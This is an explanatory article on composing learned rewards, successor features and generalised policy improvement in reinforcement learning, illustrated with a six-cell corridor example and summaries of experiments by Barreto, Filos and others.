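# Composing learned rewards and successor features to solve unseen task combinations

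## Rewards, values, policies, and what it means to combine tasks

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program or robot) acts step by step in an environment and learns to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Learning a single task this way usually takes a great deal of trial and error, so researchers look for ways to reuse what an agent learned on earlier tasks. One way is composition, in which the agent builds its solution to a new task from tasks it already knows.

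An agent may learn the known tasks by watching others. Suppose one demonstrator walks around a grid collecting red coins and another collects green ones. The agent receives only demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions with no rewards attached. It is then asked to do something nobody has demonstrated, such as collecting red coins while avoiding green ones, or treating a red coin as worth two green ones. Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, built a test of this kind in a small grid world called CoinGrid. They recorded trained agents that preferred different colours, then gave their learner four tasks, one for each combination of positive or negative value for red and green coins. How well a learner does on such tasks depends partly on what it extracted from the recordings, which might be a rule for acting or a score that explains the demonstrators'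 behaviour.

### States, rewards and values

We can define the terms using a much smaller world, a corridor of six cells numbered −2 to +3 from left to right. The agent starts in cell 0, with a red coin in cell −2 and a green coin in cell +3. At each step it moves one cell left or right. Entering a coin's cell ends the episode (one run of the task), so the agent never collects more than one coin.

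The *state* s is the agent's current situation, here its cell, and the *action* a is its move. The *dynamics* p(s′ | s, a) give the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. In the corridor every move succeeds, so these probabilities are all 0 or 1. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always go left" and "pick a direction at random" are both policies.

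A *reward function* r(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step. For the red task it is 1 for the step into the red coin's cell and 0 for every other step, and the green task works the same way with the green coin. The agent maximises the discounted sum of its rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the red coin brings 0.9 from the start, because its reward arrives on the second step. The green coin, one step further away, brings 0.81.

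The *value function* V is the expected discounted sum from a given state under a given policy:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s].

Its companion Q fixes the first action as well:

Q(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Under the best policy for each task, the values in the four cells without a coin are as follows.

| Cell | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V, red task | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
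| V, green task | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

For the red task, Q(0, left) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, while Q(0, right) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, because stepping right wastes one step going out and another coming back. An agent can act well using only Q, by taking the action with the highest Q in each state.

### Copying behaviour and inferring its purpose

*Behavioural cloning* is the direct way to learn from demonstrations. It treats them as a prediction problem and looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable, by minimising

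−Σ log π(a | s)

over the recorded pairs of state and action. The result is a policy and nothing more. From a demonstrator who collects the red coin, the clone learns to go left in cells 0 and −1. The recording contains no other cells, so what the clone does in cell +1 depends on how the learning program happens to generalise.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) goes after the purpose. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In symbols, it seeks an r for which

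E[Σ γᵗrₜ | demonstrator] ≥ E[Σ γᵗrₜ | π] for every policy π.

A reward of 1 for the red coin satisfies this, and it also implies that an agent in cell +1, where no demonstrator ever stood, should go left. But many other rewards satisfy it, including a reward of zero everywhere, so every IRL method needs a further principle for choosing among them. The demonstrator's two steps left also give no information about how much the demonstrator would have minded a green coin.

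Real demonstrators make mistakes, which the inequality above does not allow for. Much of the literature therefore models them as *soft-optimal*: they choose better actions more often, though not always. The formula, as Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) give it in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, is

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α).

The temperature α controls how random the demonstrator's choices are. With the red-task values above, 0.9 for left and 0.729 for right, the demonstrator goes left about 85 per cent of the time at α = 0.1 and about 54 per cent at α = 1. As α shrinks towards zero, the behaviour approaches the ordinary optimum. (In the version that Haarnoja and colleagues use, Q also includes a bonus for randomness in later choices, so their figures would differ.) Because the formula gives every action some probability, a learner can use it to score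 imperfect demonstrations, and Filos and colleagues model their demonstrators this way.

### Three kinds of task mixture

People mean at least three different things by combining tasks.

In a *weighted* mixture, each known task contributes to the new reward in proportion to a weight:

r = w_red · r_red + w_green · r_green.

If red counts twice as much as green, the weights are 2 and 1. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of an animal that values water and food differently as it grows thirsty or hungry, and a factory whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods change. In the corridor, going left from the start brings 0.9 · w_red and going right brings 0.81 · w_green, so with positive weights the agent should go right only if green counts more than 10/9 times as much as red. Weights may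 also be negative, and if both are, the best the agent can do is move back and forth in the middle without touching a coin, which neither demonstrator did.

A *logical* mixture joins tasks with "and", "or" and "not", as in "red and not green", and an outcome either satisfies the description or fails it. This differs from weighting, even when both lead to the same behaviour in a simple case. An agent for which red counts double still prefers red in every cell of the corridor, but in a longer corridor it would choose a green coin that was seven or more steps nearer, because 2 × 0.9⁷ is less than 1. Under "red and not green", collecting a green coin fails the task however near the coin is.

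The word "and" is ambiguous because researchers use it both for averaging two rewards and for taking the smaller of them. Haarnoja and colleagues average the rewards of two tasks, such as moving to a target and avoiding an obstacle, and call the result a conjunction. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, object to this use of averaging. In their example, one task is to reach the left side of a plane and the other is to reach the bottom. Only the bottom-left corner satisfies both, but the average gives partial credit to a point on the left that is nowhere near the bottom. They instead define "and" as the smaller of the two rewards at each point, which gives no partial credit. Averaging is a sensible model when one objective can make up for a shortfall in the other, but it misleads when both are strict requirements.

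A *sequential* mixture orders tasks in time, such as red and then green. The corridor cannot express this as it stands, because the episode ends at the first coin. If it continued, the agent would have to go left from cell 0 at the start, but right from the same cell on its way back with the red coin. No policy that depends only on the cell can do both. The usual remedy is to add to the state a record of whether the agent already has the red coin. In *Skill Machines*, Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) do this in general with a finite state machine, which tracks the task's progress through a set of stages. They also point out that many tasks need both logic and order. An agent that has learned to fetch blue objects and to fetch boxes can fetch a blue object and then a box, but those two skills alone are not enough if the first object must be blue and not a box, and the second must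 be a box that is not blue.

### What stays the same when the task changes

Most work on combining tasks assumes that the dynamics stay fixed and only the task changes. In the corridor, this means that the agent walks on the same floor as the demonstrators did, and that the floor has not become slippery since. Barreto and colleagues define a family of tasks that share states, actions, dynamics and discount and differ only in their reward weights. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) compares recent methods in the same setting. The Boolean task algebra has stricter conditions, since its theorems require deterministic dynamics and tasks that differ only in the rewards at their end states. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (Abdolshah, Le and colleagues, 2021) criticises the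 transfer literature for assuming fixed dynamics, because the dynamics also change in many real problems.

Composition usually keeps the environment fixed and varies the task, but the best-known argument for rewards over policies concerns the opposite case, where the task is fixed and the environment changes. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's claim that no other definition of a task, including the policy, is as "succinct, robust, and transferable" as its reward function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the usual reason: a slight change in the environment, such as noisier movement, can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward still applies. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same contrast between a reward and a cloned policy, which is tied to the dynamics it was trained under.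 A cloned policy's main disadvantage disappears when the environment stays fixed, so the argument may be sound and still leave open whether rewards are better to compose than policies.

It also matters how much work the agent may do once the new task arrives. You can solve a corridor by hand, but for a robot with cameras, solving each mixture from scratch would defeat the purpose of reuse. The usual standard is *zero-shot*, meaning the agent must perform the new task with no further training on it. Di Ventura and colleagues also exclude explicit planning and any "substantial computation" at that stage, though they admit that there is no agreed threshold for "substantial".

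### Three answers

The question is which kind of knowledge about old tasks gives an agent the best start on an unseen mixture of them, and whether rewards have the advantage that many writers claim. The literature contains three broad answers.

One view is that rewards are the best thing to combine. Any weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward with a clear meaning, but there is no obvious way to add two cloned policies. For example, an agent that chooses at random between "go left" and "go right" at every step ends at the red coin three times in five and takes six steps on average, whatever the relative worth of the coins. The hard part of combining rewards is finding the behaviour that maximises the new reward. Barreto and colleagues make this easier with successor features, which predict how much of each rewarded thing a known policy will collect, and generalised policy improvement, which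 takes the action in each state that looks best under any known policy. *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that learned one policy for seeking coffee and one for seeking food, and could then seek coffee while avoiding food without any training in avoidance.

Another answer is that yes-or-no goals and rules combine best, and that numerical reward makes combining tasks harder. The Boolean task algebra still uses rewards, but of a restricted, two-valued kind. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) goes further and drops the reward function altogether. It describes a task by a goal and a set of constraints, and the agent maximises the probability of reaching the goal without violating a constraint. One reason for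 dropping reward is that a value leaves out too much information. In the corridor, a value of 0.81 at the start could mean a green coin worth 1 three steps away or a red coin worth 0.9 two steps away, and you can't tell which from the value alone. Ringstrom and Schrater's method records when and where the goal or the violation occurs.

The remaining answer is that policies combine well enough by themselves. If a policy is soft-optimal, the logarithm of its action probabilities equals Q/α plus a term that is the same for every action in that state. Multiplying the probabilities of two such policies therefore ranks the actions exactly as adding their Q functions would, without first inferring a reward. Haarnoja and colleagues trained skills separately and added their Q functions to get a real robot arm to stack Lego blocks while avoiding a tower in its way. They note that the sum is generally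 not the true Q function of the combined task. Their guarantee is strongest when the two policies agree on an action, or when each is indifferent to what the other prefers.

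## The case for rewards: weighted mixtures solved with successor features

Adding the Q functions of two tasks, as Haarnoja and colleagues did for their robot arm, can give a total higher than any agent can collect. In the corridor, a step left from the start has a Q of 0.9 on the red task and 0.656 on the green one, which add up to 1.556. But the episode ends at the first coin, so an agent can collect at most 0.9 from the start. The sum is too high because the red value is the return for carrying on to the red coin after the first step, while the green value is the return for turning round and going to the green coin, and an agent cannot do both in one episode.

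Rewards avoid this problem because a reward scores one step and assumes nothing about the steps after it. A mixture that nobody has demonstrated is just a new list of weights, and what the agent has learned about how its actions change the world still holds. Barreto and colleagues describe the dynamics and the reward as separate modules, so an agent whose task changes has to relearn only the weights.

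There are infinitely many ways to weigh two goals against each other, so an agent cannot learn a separate policy for each. Barreto and colleagues illustrate the alternative with an agent that walks to its office each morning and stops for coffee on the way. One route has length 4 and passes a café with three-star coffee and five-star food. If distance matters one and a half times as much as coffee, and food does not matter at all, the route is worth −1.5 × 4 + 3 = −3. An agent with an ordinary value function stores only the −3, which contains no information about the food, so it cannot use that value to reassess the route on a morning when it is hungry. An agent that stored the 4, the 3 and the 5 separately can reweigh them immediately. If food now counts as much as coffee, the route is worth −6 + 3 + 5 = 2.

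An agent with a complete map of the town could also work this out, but it would have to learn the map first and then search it every morning. Storing a few totals for each known route takes less work.

### Successor features

The features φ(s, a, s′) are a vector of measured quantities for each step, and the vector w holds the weight of each quantity in the task at hand. The reward is their weighted sum:

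r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + …

In the corridor, φ has two entries. The first equals 1 when the agent enters the red coin's cell, the second equals 1 when it enters the green coin's cell, and each is 0 otherwise. The red task is w = (1, 0), the green task is w = (0, 1), and a task in which red counts double is w = (2, 1). Any reward can be written in this form, because a designer can always add the reward itself as a feature, but the form helps only when a short list of features serves many tasks.

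Now take any policy π and substitute this reward into the definition of Q:

Q_π(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

= E[φ₀ · w + γφ₁ · w + γ²φ₂ · w + …]

= E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …] · w

= ψ_π(s, a) · w.

The expectation is over everything that may happen when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. Since w is the same at every step, it can be factored out of the expectation. This leaves ψ_π(s, a), the *successor features*, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature under π. They correspond to the 4, the 3 and the 5 in the commute example.

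An agent can learn ψ without adding up whole episodes, because the features collected from now on are the features of the next step plus the discounted features collected after it:

ψ_π(s, a) = E[φ(s, a, s′) + γψ_π(s′, π(s′))].

This is the *Bellman equation* for successor features. It has the same form as the equation for Q, with features in place of rewards, so any algorithm that learns Q can also learn ψ. For the policy "go left", a step left from cell −1 collects the red coin, which gives ψ = (1, 0). A step left from cell 0 collects nothing and leads to cell −1, so ψ = (0, 0) + 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0). For the policy "go right", the same calculation, working back from the green coin, gives ψ = (0, 0.81) for a step right from the start.

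The formula Q_π = ψ_π · w is exact for every w because the policy π stays fixed as the weights change. The optimal policy changes with the weights, so adding the optimal Q functions of two tasks generally gives a return that no single policy can achieve. If the agent doesn't know the weights, it can estimate them by regression, finding the w for which φ · w best fits the rewards it receives. In the corridor, one visit to each coin is enough to determine them.

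*Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the *successor representation*, which stores predictions about the future instead of a single value. For each state, it predicts how often the agent will visit every other state under its current policy, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each predicted visit count by the reward in that state and summing gives the value. Dayan mainly wanted to improve generalisation between states, and argued that a learner should treat two states as similar when similar states follow them. Barreto and colleagues replaced the list of states with arbitrary features, which made the idea usable in continuous spaces and with neural networks. They also note that some inverse reinforcement learning methods, starting with Ng and Russell's, write the value function in much the same way. An agent can therefore use one representation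 both to infer a reward from demonstrations and to reuse it.

### Generalised policy improvement

Successor features tell an agent how well each policy it knows would do on a new task. On their own they would let it pick the best of those policies and follow it to the end. *Generalised policy improvement* (GPI) does better by choosing again in every state. Suppose the agent has a library of policies π₁, …, πₙ and has learned ψᵢ for each of them. Given a new w, it computes Qᵢ(s, a) = ψᵢ(s, a) · w and acts by the rule

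π(s) = the action a with the largest maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a).

For each possible action, the agent calculates how much reward it would collect if it took that action and then followed whichever known policy suits the task best from there. It takes the action with the highest total and repeats the calculation at the next state.

Two policies and two directions give four options at the start of the corridor. The table lists each option's successor features and its value under four sets of weights, with red first.

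| First step, then policy | ψ | w = (1, 1) | w = (0.5, 1) | w = (−1, 1) | w = (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then "go left" | (0.9, 0) | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Left, then "go right" | (0, 0.66) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.66 |
| Right, then "go left" | (0.73, 0) | 0.73 | 0.36 | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| Right, then "go right" | (0, 0.81) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| GPI's first step | | left | right | right | left |

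With equal weights, the agent goes left because the red coin is nearer. When red counts half as much as green, the red coin is worth only 0.45 from the start, and the agent goes right. It also goes right when red carries a penalty, and would turn away from the red coin even if it started beside it, although neither demonstrator ever avoided a coin. In cell −1, a step left gives an immediate reward of −1, while a step right followed by "go right" yields 0.73.

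In the last column, both coins carry a penalty, so all four options end in a loss. The smallest loss comes from stepping left and then following "go right", because that delays the penalty longest. In cell −1 the agent compares its options again. Stepping left loses 1, while stepping right and then following "go right" loses 0.73, so the agent returns to cell 0 and faces the original choice. It moves back and forth forever and never incurs a penalty. This is the best possible behaviour on this task, and it beats both of the policies GPI combined, which lose 0.9 and 0.81.

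Barreto and colleagues proved that GPI never does worse than the best policy in the library, in any state. In symbols, for every s and a,

Q_π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a).

To see why, write Q_max(s, a) for the right-hand side. Imagine an agent that takes action a in state s, makes one GPI choice in the next state s′, and then follows the known policy that looked best for that choice. It collects

E[r + γ · max_b Q_max(s′, b)],

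where b ranges over the actions available in s′. Compare this with what the agent would collect by following a known policy πᵢ from s′ onwards. The maximum over all actions is at least as large as the value of the one action that πᵢ would take, so the expression is at least E[r + γQ_max(s′, πᵢ(s′))]. Since Q_max is the largest of the known values, this in turn is at least E[r + γQᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′))], which is just Qᵢ(s, a). The argument works for every policy in the library, so one GPI choice followed by a known policy is at least as good as the best known policy by itself.

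The agent can then make a second GPI choice before it falls back on a known policy, and by the same reasoning this cannot lower its total. The same is true of every further GPI choice. As the number of GPI choices grows, the discounted reward the agent collects after the fallback approaches zero. In the limit the agent uses GPI at every step, and its value is still at least Q_max.

Real agents only estimate Q. If no estimate is wrong by more than ε, the guarantee weakens to

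Q_π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ).

At any one step, GPI may choose an action whose value is overestimated by ε over one whose value is underestimated by ε, and so lose up to 2ε. The discounted sum of these losses over all future steps is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε at γ = 0.9. The errors matter because GPI takes a maximum, which tends to select overestimates. Barreto and colleagues therefore had their agent keep correcting the successor features it had just used to choose an action. In an experiment with neural networks, they also shifted the rewards to make them all positive, since otherwise an untrained network could dominate the maximum.

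### How far from the best the agent can be

Doing at least as well as the known policies is a weak promise if all of them are poor on the new task. A further theorem limits the gap to the best possible behaviour. Suppose that the library holds the optimal policies for tasks with weights w₁, …, wₙ, and write Q* for the best achievable value on a new task w. Then

Q*(s, a) − Q_π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε).

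Here ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance between the new weights and those of a known task, and the minimum is the distance to the nearest known task. φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector on any step. The product of φ_max and the minimum distance is the most that the new reward can differ from the nearest known one on a single step. As before, ε is the estimation error.

The factor of 2 arises because two differences add up. If two rewards never differ by more than δ on a step, a policy's discounted totals under them differ by at most δ/(1 − γ). The old policy's value can be that much lower on the new task than on its own, and the best value on the new task can exceed the best value on the old one by the same amount.

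The bound is loose in the corridor. For w = (0.5, 1) the nearest known task is (0, 1), at a distance of 0.5. With γ = 0.9 and φ_max = 1, the bound allows a loss of up to 20 × 0.5 = 10. But no policy in the corridor can collect more than 1 on this task, so the bound excludes no policy, and the actual loss is zero. For the bound to guarantee a loss below 0.1, the agent would need to have solved a task within 0.005 of the new one. The theorem supports the idea that an agent does better on tasks close to those it has solved, but it does not explain why GPI often does well on distant tasks. For that we have to look at experiments.

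Barreto and colleagues still draw practical advice from it. An agent with limited memory can skip storing a policy for a task whose weights are close to those of a task it has already solved. Or it can spread its known tasks over the range of weights it expects to meet, although GPI can still miss the best behaviour when no policy in the library leads towards it.

The bound also assumes that the features can express the new reward exactly. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, removed this assumption. Let r be any new reward at all, r̂ the closest reward that the features can express, and rⱼ the rewards of the known tasks. The loss is then at most

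2/(1 − γ) · (‖r − r̂‖ + minⱼ ‖r̂ − rⱼ‖ + ε),

where ‖·‖ now stands for the largest difference on any single step. The only new term is ‖r − r̂‖, the part of the reward that the features miss. Suppose that every step in the corridor also cost 0.01. Neither coin feature can express a cost for walking, so r and r̂ differ by 0.01, and the bound grows by 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. An agent with slightly wrong features should therefore do slightly worse, without failing altogether.

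### Rewards as features

This leaves open where the features come from. In the corridor they are obvious, but a robot with a camera has no ready-made list of them. The 2018 paper simply uses the rewards of the known tasks as the features.

Suppose that good features φ exist but are unknown, and that each known task i has reward rᵢ = φ · wᵢ. Stacking the known rewards into a vector **r** and the known weights into a matrix W gives **r** = Wφ. If the known tasks include as many linearly independent ones as there are features, then φ = W†**r**, where W† is the pseudo-inverse of W. Any reward that is a weighted sum of the features is then also a weighted sum of the known rewards, with different weights. The designer can therefore check whether the tasks of interest are mixtures of tasks the agent already has, instead of looking for hidden features.

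Successor features then become ordinary Q values. Entry j of ψᵢ(s, a) is the value of policy i on task j, so the agent has to evaluate every policy on every known task. In the corridor example, the pair (0.9, 0) for "go left" is its value on the red task followed by its value on the green task.

There was also an engineering reason for this. Barreto and colleagues had found it unstable to learn features and successor features at the same time. Each change in the features makes the successor features out of date, and the successor features determine how the agent behaves and so the data used to learn the features. Rewards avoid this circular dependence because the agent observes them directly.

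This result is very important to the case that rewards are good building blocks. If an agent has inferred a reward for each demonstrator, those rewards can serve as the features for every weighted mixture of what the demonstrators wanted. Filos and colleagues start a step earlier, by learning shared features from the demonstrations.

### The experiments

Barreto and colleagues ran their main experiment in a simulated two-dimensional space divided into four rooms. The rooms held twelve objects of three classes and a goal that was always worth 1. The reward for picking up an object depended on its class. Every 20,000 steps the experimenters drew new rewards for the three classes at random between −1 and 1, so an object worth collecting on one task might be worth avoiding on the next. Each agent went through 250 tasks in a row.

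Their agent stored a new set of successor features after each task and applied GPI to all the stored sets. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, which learned each task from scratch. They also compared it with *probabilistic policy reuse*, which also kept its old policies but had to find out by trial which ones helped on the new task. Over 30 runs, the agents with successor features collected on average more than twice as much reward as policy reuse, which collected about twice as much as Q-learning.

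All the agents kept learning during each task, so these figures measure learning over a long sequence of tasks and are not zero-shot results. The agents also received a signal whenever the task changed, and they could store any number of policies.

Some versions of the agent received features that described the rewards exactly. Others learned their features from data that Q-learning had collected on the first 20 tasks, and these agents performed well sooner. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the learned features were active almost everywhere in the rooms, giving the agent more frequent feedback. When they added irrelevant features and random noise, performance declined gradually, which is consistent with the theory.

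In a supplementary experiment, the agent ran without GPI, using only its current successor features, which it carried over from one task to the next. It started ahead of policy reuse, but the two eventually levelled off at about the same performance. With GPI, the agent stayed ahead throughout. This is the most informative comparison in the paper for anyone choosing between rewards and policies. Policy reuse had a library of old policies but couldn't predict their value under a new reward, while the agent without GPI could predict values under a new reward but had no library. The agent with GPI had both the library and the predictions.

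The same paper includes a test closer to zero-shot. A simulated robot arm with two joints had to reach one of 12 target positions. The experimenters trained it on only four of them, for 200,000 steps each, and as it trained it also improved on the other eight. The designers had foreseen those eight tasks, however, because the features were the (negated) distances to all 12 targets. While training on the four, the agent was already learning to predict how close each of its policies would bring the arm to the other eight. The weights for the 12 tasks are also all equally far apart, so the bound cannot distinguish easy test targets from hard ones.

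The 2018 paper moved the problem into three dimensions. Its agent saw only a first-person 84 × 84 pixel image of a room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons. Picking up an object gave a reward that depended on its type, and a new object of the same type then appeared elsewhere in the room. During training, the agent used the rewards of a few base tasks as features, and none of these tasks had penalties. The experimenters then tested it on nine new tasks, some with only positive rewards, some with only negative rewards and some with both.

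One version of the agent learned only the new task's weights. It performed well almost at once, while the comparison agents, which learned the new tasks by Q-learning, took many millions of steps to improve. The Q-learning agents eventually matched or outperformed it on some tasks. Another version also trained a new policy for the task and added it to the library. It outperformed the other methods on almost every task.

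When all the rewards were positive, the old policies were enough, and GPI kept switching between them. When some rewards were negative, GPI gradually chose the new policy more often, and the agent that had one began to outperform the agent without one. The old policies were surprisingly good at avoiding objects they had not been trained to avoid, but a policy trained for the task was better.

The experimenters also trained the agent on base tasks that left it unable to represent different rewards for the last two object types. They then tested it on tasks that rewarded the two types differently. This limitation hurt the results on some tasks but usually not by much, which fits the extended bound.

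In *Fast reinforcement learning with generalized policy updates*, Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020) presented the approach to a wider scientific audience and argued that complex decision problems break down naturally into tasks that unfold in sequence or in parallel. The agent with one policy for coffee and one for food comes from this paper. It moved around a ten-by-ten grid with ten objects, and each time it picked one up, another appeared in a random place. The researchers tested many weightings, from wanting both kinds of object equally to wanting only to avoid one of them. Q-learning had to learn each task from scratch, while GPI reused the same two policies for all of them. When the task was to seek coffee and avoid food, GPI's average score over 100 runs was reasonable from the start, while Q-learning's started far lower but eventually passed it. The same group also used GPI to make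 a simulated four-legged robot walk in any direction after it had learned to walk in three.

The later experiments agree that GPI gives an agent a good start on a new mixture, and that further learning on the mixture often improves on it. The start can be very useful when training takes hundreds of millions of steps, as in the 3D room. But most of these tests had objects with separate rewards and a fixed set of types, which suits weighted sums very well. They give much less evidence about tasks in which the agent must meet two conditions at once or do things in a certain order.

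### What the library contributes

The method does combine rewards, as its supporters sometimes say, but its behaviour comes from a library of policies, and the rewards determine how the agent uses them. A thought experiment in the 2018 paper shows this dependence on the policies. If the base tasks had penalties instead of rewards, the features would still describe the same range of tasks, since a negative weight turns a penalty back into a reward. But the best policy on every base task would be to stand still, so GPI would have no useful policies to work with.

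The same thing happens in the corridor if both demonstrators dislike coins and pace between cells 0 and +1. Their successor features at the start are (0, 0) in both directions, so every set of weights gives a value of zero and the agent has no reason to go anywhere, even if it knows the new reward perfectly. It would pick up a coin only if it happened to be next to one. It could still solve the task by learning or planning from scratch, but it would lose the speed that made successor features attractive.

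The reward weights let the agent evaluate a mixture that nobody has demonstrated, which a cloned policy cannot do by itself. The policies limit which behaviours the agent can put together without further training. A fair comparison with methods that combine policies directly should therefore give both sides the same library of policies, as the four-room experiment nearly did.

*Successor Feature Sets* (2021) criticises ordinary successor features for assuming a fixed policy or list of policies. It proposes a representation intended to replace this library by letting an agent reason about many policies at once. The approach builds on a planning method that is already hard to scale, and the implementation does not work in large, unknown environments.

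Other researchers kept successor features and looked for better basic features, aiming for an agent that could solve any reward zero-shot without a designer who knows the tasks in advance. *Does Zero shot Reinforcement Learning Exist* identifies successor features as one of two approaches to this problem and notes how much they depend on the choice of basic features. With features computed from how the environment's states connect to one another, agents using successor features scored close to agents trained on each task with its reward.

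GPI is also a hypothesis about how people solve new tasks. McMaster (2024) describes earlier findings that people tend to reuse solutions from old tasks, and that successor features with GPI predict how they do it when the tasks share an environment and differ only in reward. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* tests the same idea. In its design, GPI over every policy that a person tried in training makes the same predictions as full planning. The predictions differ only if the library is limited to the best policies from the training tasks. An artificial agent with a rich enough library can therefore behave as if it had planned, and much of the difference between GPI and planning depends on which policies the library leaves out.

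People may also draw on solutions to tasks they have not pursued. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) proposes that people working on one task also simulate how they would have pursued another that was within reach, and store what they learn. In a small grid world, this account, called Multitask Preplay, predicted better than traditional planning and predictive representations how people would handle tasks they had not pursued, even when people did not know those tasks would come up. It made similarly good predictions in Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Artificial agents that used the method also learned behaviour that transferred to new Craftax worlds in which the same tasks tended to occur together. If this account is right, an agent could add to its library when idle by practising mixtures that nobody has asked for yet.

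## Learning reward components from demonstrations

To use generalised policy improvement, an agent needs features φ, weights w for the new task, and successor features ψ for every policy in its library. Barreto and colleagues' agents could learn any of these that the designers had not supplied because they observed rewards during training, but an agent that has only watched others has no rewards to learn from.

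Filos and colleagues found a way to learn all three from such recordings. The demonstrators may pursue different goals with different degrees of skill, and they need not be trying to teach anything. The learner needs only the states, the actions and a label that identifies who made each recording.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning usually derives values from rewards and behaviour from values. An agent that knows φ learns ψ by *temporal difference learning*, using the Bellman equation, and then acts on ψ · w. Filos and colleagues reverse this order with *inverse temporal difference learning* (ITD), which infers values from behaviour and rewards from values.

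It starts with the behaviour. ITD treats each demonstrator k as soft-optimal, with values of the form ψₖ · wₖ:

πₖ(a | s) = exp(ψₖ(s, a) · wₖ) / Σ_b exp(ψₖ(s, b) · wₖ).

The learner uses behavioural cloning, adjusting ψₖ and wₖ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible under this formula. The formula has no temperature because lengthening wₖ has the same effect as lowering the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the red demonstrator in the corridor goes left from the start about 85 per cent of the time, and the formula reproduces this with w = (10, 0). A demonstrator with the same goal who often went the wrong way would get a shorter w.

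The learner then obtains the features by rearranging the Bellman equation:

φ(s, a) = ψₖ(s, a) − γψₖ(s′, a′),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action in the recording. For the policy "go left", ψ is (0.9, 0) in cell 0 and (1, 0) in cell −1. The step between those cells therefore has features (0.9, 0) − 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0, 0), and the step into the coin's cell has features (1, 0). The subtraction puts the whole reward on the coin.

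This calculation assumes that cloning found the right ψ, but cloning can only partly do so. The cloning formula depends on how the actions in a state compare with one another, so the learned reward may differ from the true one by potential shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

With several demonstrators, no single φ will fit every ψₖ at first. The learner reduces the average size of the mismatch,

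‖ψₖ(s, a) − φ(s, a) − γψₖ(s′, a′)‖,

over the recorded steps of all the demonstrators. It adjusts both φ and the ψₖ, but holds the last term still during each update so that it has a steady target. It alternates between this step and cloning. When both fit, φ · wₖ is an estimate of demonstrator k's reward.

Sharing one φ among all the demonstrators also determines entries of ψ that cloning does not. Cloning constrains only the product ψₖ · wₖ, so with w = (10, 0), the green entries of the red demonstrator's ψ could take any value without affecting the fit. The agent needs those entries to work out what "go left" would earn on a task that involves green coins. The mismatch term supplies them. The green demonstrator's recordings show which steps have the green feature, and the Bellman equation makes the red demonstrator's ψ add up that feature along the red demonstrator's path.

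However, the recordings contain only the actions the demonstrators took. If the red demonstrator never stepped right from some cell, no recorded step determines the green entry of ψ for that move, so the neural network has to extrapolate it. GPI compares every action in every state, so it uses these extrapolated values too. Filos and colleagues train two estimates of each ψ to counter overestimation.

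A penalty on large weights encourages the learner to explain each demonstrator with few features. The learned features are unlabelled, but in CoinGrid the first three responded most strongly to red, green and yellow coins respectively. With too few features, the learner could not represent the differences between the demonstrators' rewards, but extra features had little effect.

### Adding a task of the agent's own

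ITD produces a library of policies with their successor features. The full method, *ΨΦ-learning*, places an agent in the same environment with its own task, whose rewards it observes. The agent estimates its own w by regression on those rewards, learns its own ψ by reinforcement learning, and applies GPI to its own policy and the demonstrators' policies. A demonstrator's policy influences the agent only where that policy has the highest predicted value on the agent's task.

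Filos and colleagues tested this on a simulated highway, where the agent watched the cars around it. When the other drivers had the same goal as the agent, imitation methods learned fastest, and ΨΦ-learning was competitive with them. When the other cars stood still and the agent had to accelerate past them into a particular lane, imitation did very badly, while ΨΦ-learning performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. When the other drivers had their own preferences about speed, lane and following distance, ΨΦ-learning beat every alternative. Each result comes from only three runs, but the pattern is what GPI should produce.

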